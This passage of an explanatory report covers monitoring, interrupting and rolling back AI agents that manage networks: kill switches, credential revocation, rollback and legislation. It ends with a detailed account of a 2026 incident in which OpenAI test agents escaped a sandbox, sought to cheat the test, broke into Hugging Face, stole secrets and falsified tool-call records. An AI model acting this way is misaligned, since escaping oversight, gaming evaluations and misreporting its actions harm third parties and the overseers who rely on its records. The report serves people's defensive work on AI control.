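"The agent eventually repairs every failed link" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property. However long a link has been down, the agent might still repair it later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent wouldn't repair the link either.

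Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. For example, "No link stays down for more than 300 seconds" is violated as soon as a link has been down for longer than that. Schneider likewise turns availability into a safety property by setting a maximum waiting time. But a monitor that can only stop agents still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the agents stop. Schneider acknowledges that such monitors can't enforce some safety properties.

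His results also imply that several monitors in a row enforce all of their rules together, so a gateway and a router can each enforce the rules they have the information to check. They also imply that a monitor can satisfy any ordinary safety property by blocking every action, so a count of prevented violations means little without a count of completed work.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress an agent's actions or insert their own. It proves that these "edit automata" can enforce every safety property, some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither.

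A monitor can hold actions back until they form an acceptable sequence. Suppose the rule is that an agent must move traffic off a link before shutting it, and must finish any move it starts. The monitor stores the commands for a move and sends them all only when the last one arrives. If the agent stops partway, the monitor sends none of them, and the network stays as it was. Many routers can store the commands in a draft configuration, which takes effect only when the controller commits it.

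This works only if the agent can write its later commands without seeing the effects of the earlier ones. If the agent needs to measure traffic on link B before it shuts link A, the monitor has to let its earlier commands through first. The guarantee also covers only the commands that leave the monitor. The monitor can insert a command to switch on a backup link, but the link still won't carry traffic if its cable is cut.

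### How many approvals people can give

Escalation transfers hard cases to people, who can handle only so many. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that each make 20 calls a minute, and its rules escalate 1% of the calls:

*1,000 agents × 20 calls a minute × 0.01 = 200 decisions a minute*

At 30 seconds per decision, this takes 100 people working without a pause. To staff those positions around the clock with 40-hour weeks, the operator would need about 420 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

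Ten reviewers can make 20 decisions a minute. If each agent waits for its answer before continuing, the fleet slows from 20,000 calls a minute to 2,000, the rate that produces 20 escalations a minute. At any moment, about 900 of the 1,000 agents are waiting for a decision, and each wait lasts about 45 minutes. To keep the fleet at full speed, the operator could escalate at most 0.1% of calls.

These are averages. A major fault triggers many agents at once, and the same engineers who approve changes are then busy with the fault.

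Reviewers could also spend less time on each decision, but three seconds is too short to read a router configuration. People are likely to approve a request out of habit after seeing hundreds of harmless ones. Airports face a similar problem with X-ray screening, and some insert images of weapons to test whether staff notice them. An operator could likewise insert harmful test requests, as long as the gateway never forwards them.

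Operators make fewer decisions if they approve a whole plan instead of each call, or approve a type of action once. OpenShell uses the second method for network destinations. When an agent requests an unlisted destination, the supervisor blocks the request and asks the operator. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, and NVIDIA warns that each one permanently widens the running sandbox's policy. One careless approval therefore allows every later connection from the sandbox to that destination, so approvals for changes to a network should expire when the task ends.

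### A precedent in stock markets

Stockbrokers already run in-line checks on actions that happen too fast for people to review. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before sending them. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

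The standard warning is the failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Staff had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit had no enforcement point because Knight hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013.

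Stock orders are much easier to check than agents' actions. An order has a few standard fields, including the share, the quantity and the price. A broker can multiply quantity by price to estimate each order's value, then add up these values to track its total exposure. Router commands have no comparable figure to add up. The same line of configuration may be harmless at night but cut off a hospital at noon, and two changes that are safe separately can together cause an outage.

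Operators can still borrow the idea of a total limit. A gateway can track how many routers the fleet has changed in the past hour, or what share of a region's links is out of service, and refuse the next change when that figure reaches a maximum. Such a limit would restrict how far a bad change could spread, but it wouldn't identify which changes are bad.

### When the checker fails

If every action needs a check, an outage of the checker affects every agent. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If each call must pass through four such gateways that fail independently, at least one is down for nearly three hours a month.

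During an outage, as with a failed signature, the enforcement point can fail closed and block every call, or fail open and allow them all. The fleet of 1,000 agents makes 200,000 calls in ten minutes. Suppose that 1% of them change the network, that one unchecked change in 10,000 causes a $1 million outage, and that blocking any call costs $1 in delayed work.

| Response to a ten-minute outage | Calls blocked | Expected cost |
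|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | $200,000 |
| Block everything | 200,000 | $200,000 |
| Allow reads, block changes | 2,000 | $2,000 |

Separating reads from changes is clearly better than either extreme in this example, although reads that expose confidential data should wait too. The 2,000 blocked changes may also include urgent repairs, which the calculation leaves out. One of them could even be the repair to a failed link that cut the gateway off from the decision point.

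NVIDIA recommends that when a control is missing or outdated, the system switch to a safer state that the operator has approved in advance. For systems that have to stay available, that may mean limited operation instead of an abrupt stop. On a network, the gateway could keep a recent copy of the policy and allow reads and a short list of tested repairs. Other changes would wait for an engineer, who would need an out-of-band channel to approve them.

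If OpenShell can't enforce its basic file protections, it won't start an agent. It also refuses a connection when evidence about the program's identity is missing. But if it can't apply some of the operator's additional file rules, by default it still starts the agent and logs a serious warning. Operators can change this default so that the agent doesn't start, and they probably should for agents that can change a network.

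A checker can also keep running without protecting anything, for example because somebody left it in `audit` mode or loaded an old policy. Every call then succeeds, so the problem doesn't show in the agents' work. To detect this, an operator can regularly send a forbidden change for a spare router through the gateway and raise an alarm if the router accepts it.

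## Stopping agents and undoing their changes

Some harmful actions will pass every check, so operators also need ways to interrupt agents that are already running and to reverse what they have changed. Ma and colleagues set four requirements for this:

- INT-1: the supervisor can immediately stop or redirect a running agent. It can pause the agent and keep its state, or terminate it, with or without an instant rollback (a return to an earlier state by reversing changes).
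- INT-2: the supervisor can reverse actions that the agent has already taken.
- INT-3: an agent can pass a decision up to a higher authority, along with the state of its task and its reasoning so far, so that whoever takes over doesn't have to start again.
- INT-4: the supervisor can correct an agent by clarifying the request, adding a limit, supplying missing facts or editing the agent's pending steps.

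INT-1 requires an emergency stop to work whatever state the model is in. An agent in an endless reasoning loop may never read a message telling it to stop, and an agent waiting for a tool's reply may read nothing until the reply arrives. The command therefore has to go to something the agent doesn't control, such as the operating system, a gateway or the service that issues its credentials. INT-3 lacks this protection because an agent must recognise that it is in difficulty before it can ask for help.

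### From a correction to a blocked route

Operators have at least seven ways to intervene. The times below are estimates based on how each mechanism works, because neither ICON draft includes measurements.

| Intervention | Mechanism | Time to take effect | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Supervisor sends new instructions or edits pending steps | At the next step, often seconds | Little, but the agent may misread the correction |
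| Narrow permissions | Decision point changes the rules, for example to read-only | At the next call, once the gateway has the new rule | A task may stop halfway |
| Pause | Framework waits between steps, or the operating system freezes the process | When the current step ends, or within milliseconds | Locks stay in place; connections may time out |
| Terminate | Operating system ends the process | Milliseconds to seconds | Lost state; half-finished changes |
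| Revoke credentials | Issuer withdraws the agent's token or key | Seconds with a signal, otherwise when the token expires | Every process that shares the credential |
| Isolate the host | A switch, firewall or network card cuts off the server | Under a second to several seconds | Other agents on the server, and its telemetry |
| Block addresses or routes | Routers discard traffic to or from an address | Usually seconds within one network | Everyone who uses the address |

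The order is only rough, because revoking a credential that one agent uses may do less damage than killing that agent in the middle of a change.

A pause in the agent's framework takes effect between steps, so it fails when a step never ends. Linux can instead freeze a process with a signal that no program can ignore, which satisfies INT-1. But a frozen agent may still hold a lock on a router's configuration, which prevents other agents from repairing that router. The freeze also doesn't affect work the agent has handed to another machine. If the operator froze the configuration agent at second 20 of the link repair, the controller would still finish applying the change at second 30.

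A paused agent's information goes out of date, as a trial copy of the network does, so the agent should reread the network's state before it continues.

Ending an agent's process is cruder. Wu and colleagues object that it preserves no state, leaves no trace and can't target one kind of action. They want a range of responses between letting an agent run and ending its process. Some frameworks already let developers limit how many attempts an agent makes, which ends certain loops even if nobody notices them.

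### How long a credential keeps working

Agents usually identify themselves with a token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time. Many services check only the signature and the expiry time, without contacting the issuer. If the operator revokes a token at the issuer, those services keep accepting it until it expires.

*further actions = actions per second × seconds until the services refuse the token*

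An agent that takes 2 actions a second can take 2 × 900 = 1,800 more actions if it holds a new 15-minute token that nobody can revoke. If the operator revokes the token within 5 seconds, the agent can take at most 10. For the fleet of 200 agents, the totals are 360,000 and 2,000. If the operator orders the stop at a random point in an unrevocable token's life, the average number of further actions is half the maximum, provided that the operator also prevents the agent from renewing the token.

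Tokens that expire sooner reduce the damage without a revocation system. A one-minute token allows at most 120 more actions, but if the issuer fails for more than a minute, every agent loses access, perhaps in the middle of a repair. Wu and colleagues describe short-lived tokens with narrow permissions as current best practice. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular also recommends time-limited credentials so that agents don't run indefinitely.

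For faster revocation, the issuer has to tell every service that accepts the token. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, completed its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile for this purpose in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Each service subscribes to a stream of security events from the issuer.
2. When the operator ends an agent's session, the issuer writes a signed "session revoked" event that identifies the session.
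3. The issuer pushes the event to the services, or they collect it at intervals.
4. Each service verifies the signature and refuses further calls from that session.

The standard defines the messages but sets no deadline for delivery, and each service decides how to respond. Microsoft's documentation for its own version of continuous access evaluation warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. It also describes tokens that last up to 28 hours, on the assumption that a signal can revoke them sooner. Such long lifetimes may be acceptable for people's logins, but if the signal is missed, an agent making two requests per second could take 201,600 actions in 28 hours. Tokens should therefore be short-lived even where signals normally arrive in seconds, because expiry limits how long an agent keeps its access when a signal fails.

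A service can also check the token with its issuer before every call. Revocation then takes effect at the next call, but each call takes longer and the service depends on the issuer.

These methods may not end a session that is already open. Many devices check a login only when a session starts, so a controller or agent with an open connection to a router can keep using it after the operator revokes its credential. NETCONF, the IETF's protocol for configuring network devices, has a `kill-session` command that ends an open session. It aborts the operation in progress but, with one exception, doesn't reverse changes that have already taken effect.

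### Isolating hosts and blocking routes

If an agent runs on the operator's own server, the operator can isolate that server by shutting down its switch port or moving it to a quarantine network. The agent can then no longer reach routers, but its local scripts keep running and may delete files. The operator also stops receiving the agent's telemetry, unless the records are sent over an out-of-band channel.

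With a third-party agent, the operator may only be able to block addresses. It can spread a block through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to exchange information about reachable addresses. In remotely triggered blackholing, the operator first gives all its edge routers a route that discards packets. During an emergency, one router announces that traffic for the target address should follow that route, and the others start dropping it, usually within seconds. A neighbouring network that has agreed to honour such announcements can drop the traffic before it reaches the operator's network.

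Blackholing usually discards traffic *to* an address. If the operator applies it to an agent's address, the agent can still send packets but doesn't receive the replies. It can't open new connections that need a reply, although a command already on its way may still reach its target. A variant also discards packets *from* the address.

BGP Flowspec is more precise than a blackhole. It distributes filters that tell routers to slow or discard traffic matching a given source, destination, protocol, port or packet length. Suppose 500 mobile customers share one public address, and an agent belonging to one of them is flooding the operator's ordering service. Blackholing the address disconnects all 500. A Flowspec rule that discards only traffic from that address to the ordering service leaves their other traffic alone, but the other 499 customers still can't place an order. If the agent has logged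 in, the service should block its account instead.

Few networks accept Flowspec rules from their neighbours. Faulty rules also spread as quickly as correct ones. In August 2020, a faulty Flowspec rule disrupted routing at the carrier CenturyLink for hours. An operator that lets software write these rules should limit how many addresses one rule can cover and give each rule an expiry time.

### Stopping many agents at once

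A stop command that is reliable for one agent may not be reliable enough for a fleet. If it reaches each agent with a probability of 99%, and failures are independent, the chance that it reaches all 200 is:

*0.99^200 ≈ 13%*

On average, two agents keep running after the stop command. Sending it twice raises the chance that every agent stops to 98%, but only if the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A broken link to one data centre would make both attempts fail. Agents also stop at different times. If the stops are spread evenly over ten seconds, the fleet takes another 2,000 actions after the first agent stops.

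Even when every process has ended, work may continue elsewhere. Suppose the fault agent has:

- queued changes for twenty more routers at the controller;
- delegated a task to a configuration agent on another server;
- scheduled a script to run overnight;
- sent a message that is still waiting to reach a supplier's agent.

Killing the fault agent stops none of these. It may not stop the fault agent either, because Kubernetes and similar systems for running software on many servers automatically replace a process that dies. To stop it, the operator has to change the number of copies the system is set to maintain.

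The controller can block queued and delayed commands from a stopped task by checking a permission number, a method engineers call fencing. Every command carries the number that was valid when its task started. To stop the task, the operator raises the minimum number, and the controller refuses any command with a lower one, however long it has been in a queue. Fencing protects only the systems that check the number, so the message to the supplier would still get through.

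The order of operations matters too, since an agent that remains active can create new work during the stop. A sensible sequence is:

1. Make the controller refuse further commands from the task and everything it delegated.
2. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs.
3. Revoke the credentials and close open sessions.
4. Pause or terminate the processes.
5. Check the routers' own reports to confirm that changes have ceased.

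Steps 1 to 3 depend on records of who delegated what. If the agents share a credential, the operator must either revoke access for all of them or leave the task running.

### Rollback by step, task and context

After the stop, the network may still be in a harmful state. Ma and colleagues recommend three levels of rollback, each with an example.

| Level | What the supervisor reverses | Example |
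|---|---|---|
| Step | One step or several within a task | Undo a failed script on a new device but keep the software it downloaded |
| Task | Every network operation since the task began | Remove a half-built service from all the devices involved |
| Context | Changes from all related tasks in one context | Undo three repairs that an agent made while following a mistaken diagnosis |

A step-level rollback preserves the most work, but the operator must know which steps depend on others. Suppose an agent moved traffic from link A to link B and then shut A. Moving the traffic back first would send it to a closed link, so the operator has to reopen A before reversing the move. A task-level rollback should likewise undo the steps in reverse order.

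Context-level rollback covers more time, and other people and agents will have made changes in the meantime. Suppose a maintenance agent added a security filter to one of the same routers an hour ago. If the operator restores the full old configuration, the filter disappears. Reversing only the original agent's settings keeps the filter but may produce a combination that has never existed before, so the result needs the same in-line check as any new change.

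The operator should take the earlier values from the controller or the routers, not from the agent's trace.

### Confirmed commit

NETCONF's confirmed commit, an optional feature of the protocol's 2011 standard, prepares the rollback before the change takes effect:

1. The controller writes the new settings into a router's draft configuration.
2. It commits them provisionally, with a time limit such as 120 seconds. The default is 600.
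3. The router applies the settings and starts a timer.
4. If a second, confirming commit arrives in time, the settings stay. Otherwise, the router restores the earlier configuration by itself.

The automatic reversal works even when the change cuts the router off from the controller, because a missing confirmation triggers it. The outage then lasts about two minutes, instead of however long an engineer takes to drive to the site. A shorter confirmation time limit would end the outage sooner but leave less time to test the change.

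If the session that made the provisional commit ends early, the router also reverts to the old configuration, unless the controller asked for the change to persist across sessions. Using `kill-session` during a confirmed commit is therefore the exception to the rule about that command.

If the agent confirms every change automatically, the feature protects against a lost connection but not against a bad decision. A separate decision point could instead confirm each change only after the routers report that traffic is flowing. The controller would request persistence and give the decision point the identifier it needs to confirm from another session.

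Each router runs its own timer. If the controller confirms 25 of 40 routers and then loses its connection, those 25 keep the new settings and the other 15 return to the old ones. The controller can reduce this risk by testing all 40 before it confirms any, but it can't send 40 confirmations at the same instant. According to the standard, a reversal may also remove changes made through other sessions unless the controller locked the configuration first.

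### Effects outside the configuration

INT-2 requires that supervisors be able to reverse actions that an agent has taken. For some actions, nobody can.

| Agent's action | What the operator can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts a link | The link | Calls that failed in the meantime |
| Publishes a wrong DNS record | The correct record | Copies in other networks' caches |
| Sends customer data to an outsider | Access rules and passwords | The outsider's copy |
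| Tells contractors to start work | The work order, with a correction | Whatever the contractors have already done |

If the wrong DNS record has a one-hour lifetime, some users may keep reaching the wrong address for up to an hour after the operator corrects it. Leaked data doesn't expire, so although the operator can change a stolen password to limit its use, they can't control what happens to the names and addresses that leaked with it.

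Operators can make some outside effects reversible for a short time by delaying them. If outgoing messages wait 60 seconds in a queue that the operator controls, the operator can stop the agent within that minute and delete them. The same method works for a bulk data export, but not for a repair that has to happen immediately.

### What the kill switches of 2026 stop

Several vendors now sell a stop function as an "AI kill switch". The security company CrowdStrike launched one on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors agents inside a company. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the switch is supposed to stop the agent, prevent it from restarting on selected machines and cut off its access to the company network. The system logs each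 action.

When the product launched, CrowdStrike was still planning to add the ability to stop an agent's process on the endpoint, the laptop or server that runs the agent. CrowdStrike describes the product as terminating an agent where it runs, but also says the stop happens "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". Two months earlier, CrowdStrike (2026) had called the endpoint the control point for agent security.

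Cyber Daily describes CrowdStrike's planned gateway as a central control point for a company's AI traffic, including calls over MCP. The switch may not end a task, because scripts that the agent has already started may continue, as they may after a block on the network card. The separate block on network access could contain those scripts but wouldn't stop them from deleting local files. The block on restarting applies to a chosen machine or group of machines, so a copy elsewhere needs its own block.

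Competing products differ mainly in how selective they are and what triggers them. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists Straiker's switch, which can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security's, which disables one agent without disturbing others. Trust3 AI's switch can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. This avoids waiting for a person but makes false alarms more disruptive. CrowdStrike also sells automatic revocation, in which a detector withdraws an agent's access when it finds misuse. CrowdStrike claims that this happens "before damage is done", which can be true only if the detector finds the misuse before it causes harm.

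Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes a similar objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compares a kill switch to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He argues that identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did are harder than stopping it. Mitiga sells detection services, so Parnes has a commercial interest in this view, but the earlier loop-delay example supports him, since the person's decision took most of the 30 seconds.

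The switch still matters despite his objection, because a slow or partial stop lets an agent keep acting after the operator has identified it. Neither CrowdStrike's announcement nor the coverage in TechRadar and Cybernews includes a measured stop time or an independent test, so a buyer would have to test the product on its own network.

### A drill for the stop command

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a test for broadband providers. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued update to a customer's account. The agent's credential expires at the end of a maintenance window, and any task the agent delegates inherits the same limits. Halfway through, the operator withdraws permission.

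Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions halted, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded these events. Tsipursky doesn't accept a green dashboard light as proof. He also suggests using an outside evaluator, which is useful when a supplier runs part of the system. His article is an opinion piece and cites no operator that has tried the drill.

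The drill becomes more informative if the operator times each event. A result might look like this invented one:

| Event | Seconds after the order |
|---|---|
| Gateway refuses the agent's next call | 0.4 |
| Agent's process ends | 2 |
| Delegated agent makes its last call | 9 |
| Last queued change reaches a spare router | 95 |

A dashboard that monitors only the process would show a two-second stop. The operator should record the stop time as 95 seconds and then find out why the order did not stop the queue. It should repeat the drill with many agents, with the normal path to the controller cut, and with an unresponsive agent. The drill with the unresponsive agent tests INT-1 directly.

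A second drill should test recovery. The operator stops an agent after it has changed half of a group of spare routers, rolls the task back, and compares every router's configuration with a copy saved before the task.

### Who may order a stop

Before an emergency begins, a company needs to give someone the authority to stop an agent. For AI that a vendor has built into a customer's software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have that authority. The engineer on duty should be able to pause a network-management agent without asking anyone, because a pause is usually easy to reverse. Terminating a whole fleet of agents may require approval from a second person, provided that one is always available.

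In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for the halt, and stopping an agent after it has changed only half the routers it was meant to change would be unlikely to count as a halt in a safe state.

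Many network-management agents may fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, but its recitals describe these narrowly, as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and safety. An agent that reroutes traffic to improve performance may not qualify. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for the listed uses have been postponed until 2 December 2027.

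The United States has no equivalent law, only bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after an incident such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, "as soon as practicable", and the response would have to be proportionate. Officials might restrict access or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown.

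The bill would cover few systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering it to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so the bill may not cover a case like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July, which began in an internal test. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

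Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked this faster route but didn't defeat the bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

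The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, is a proposal closer to network operators' needs. It would have NIST develop guidelines for discovering agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### When several firms share one agent

Neither US kill-switch bill would give a network operator the power to stop somebody else's agent. The agent, its model, its server and the network may belong to four different firms, each able to stop only part of the activity.

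| Firm | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's owner | The agent, its queued jobs and the credentials it issued | Tasks already delegated to other firms' agents |
| Model supplier | The owner's access to the model, or the model for everyone | Scripts that the agent has already started |
| Cloud host | The server | Copies on other hosts |
| Network operator | Traffic on its network and calls to its own services | The agent's process, and traffic by other routes |

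Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, in IT Brew, considers a universal off switch nearly impossible today. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside ones from abusing their systems. Operators can also be affected by shutdowns they did not order. If the government orders a supplier to switch off a model, network-management agents that use it stop working too, perhaps during a repair. The House bill allows for moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. An operator should have its own fallback ready, even if it is only a manual procedure.

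Wu and colleagues warn that when operators buy agents from several vendors, responsibility becomes hard to enforce, technically or by contract. A contract can still specify who answers an emergency call, which kinds of stop they can carry out and how quickly they must respond. The operator should then include the supplier in its drills. If the supplier takes ten minutes to answer, an agent taking two actions a second will take 1,200 more before anyone starts to stop it.

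## Detection and response times in real incidents

Vendors rarely publish how long it takes to stop an agent, but a few companies have published dated accounts of incidents. The most detailed accounts are of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents escaped the sandbox and looked for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.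 OpenAI gave the three researchers access to its records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

### Nine days from intrusion to attribution

The times below come from OpenAI's August technical report and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

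| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First message on the new message board, stored on OpenAI's own server |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's production systems first give out internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
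| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on an internal server |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The last action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first leak of internal data. The agents' first recorded action came 50 hours before that leak, but they spent much of those 50 hours on other parties' systems, where Hugging Face had no sensors.

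Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. It gives no time for the first alarm, so it's unclear how much of the 57 hours went to noticing the agents and how much to stopping them. A language model that sorts security telemetry raised the alarm after the system correlated several signals. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's defences had already produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised their priority. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an alarm had waited over the weekend for someone to read it.

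The agents acted surprisingly slowly. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, the busiest day. That is an average of 5.3 actions a minute, compared with 120 for a single agent in the earlier 200-agent example. At that day's average pace, Hugging Face would have had to stop the intruders within 19 minutes to limit them to 100 actions. People can act that quickly if someone is on duty and has a clear alarm. The length of the delay mattered more in this case than the agents' speed, although Wu and colleagues argue that agents act too fast for people to oversee.

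The count is also a poor measure of damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was only a simulation. A detector that looked only for deletions would have missed the agents collecting passwords and source code.

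### Alarms without a stop

OpenAI had received warnings weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged something probing many machines inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

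OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. Probing machines is normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm. But agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before, and they kept them for nine days. Their activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and the engineers who came to repair it the next day discovered the unauthorised accounts.

OpenAI then took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance, although their colleagues had identified one on 27 June. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but missing a warning and failing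 to act on it are separate failures. Better sensors wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when the responders largely understood what was happening and let the run continue.

The alert of 19 July got a faster response, but OpenAI still took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of an underlying server. Hugging Face itself had already cut off the attack against it six days before these stops. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads using that family of models, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

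OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the pace of 11 July, that hour would allow about 320 actions, compared with the roughly 12,700 that Hugging Face recovered from 11 to 13 July. But the hour starts only when a monitor finds something, and the targets depend on staff responding. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

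It also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and notify other companies. In June, the alert arrived within about a day, but stopping the activity took another eight days.

### Records that nobody had read

Much of the evidence was on OpenAI's own machines, and comparing it with even a crude baseline of normal use should have raised an alarm. The server's cache contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues identified 1.2 million of these as parts of messages and files that agents had sent one another. From a sample of the rest, they judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the server.

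The first message on this board appeared more than 60 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, but it had mainly used its reasoning monitors on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible, but OpenAI designed or adjusted the monitor with the incident in mind and gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary runs. A page would also have helped only if it had led to a different decision from the one made on 27 June.

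In preliminary experiments on the recorded runs, OpenAI also tried an in-line check in which a second model reviews risky tool calls. The check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI offers it to customers but hadn't applied it to the test.

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or 31 working years, to read them all. The team therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The team found no instance of the model misleading them on purpose, but couldn't rule it out.

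Hugging Face used AI for the same reason and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, a job it estimates would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers. Operators who plan to investigate incidents with a model should check beforehand whether it will accept such data.

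### Records that were missing

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the missing times. It did retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, which Wijk and colleagues used to check their own estimates. The reviewers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments.

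Hugging Face's own logs covered only part of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the sequence from the agent's logs on an outside sandbox, which it matched with records from its own platform. Without the outside logs, the company would have seen little of the first two days.

The companies' timelines don't fully agree either. According to noze, agents ran commands with full rights on an outside machine from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed use of full rights, on what appears to be the same machine, at 11:34. This gap of seven and a half hours is longer than OpenAI took to respond on 19 July. It may reflect different logs or different standards of proof. Investigators should therefore treat a lag calculated from two organisations' records as approximate, even when both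 give times to the minute.

According to noze, Hugging Face used network flow logs to rule out a bulk copy of one internal database that the agents had read.

### One intrusion, two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. By then, Hugging Face's evidence already included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI's systems held records of what its agents had stolen.

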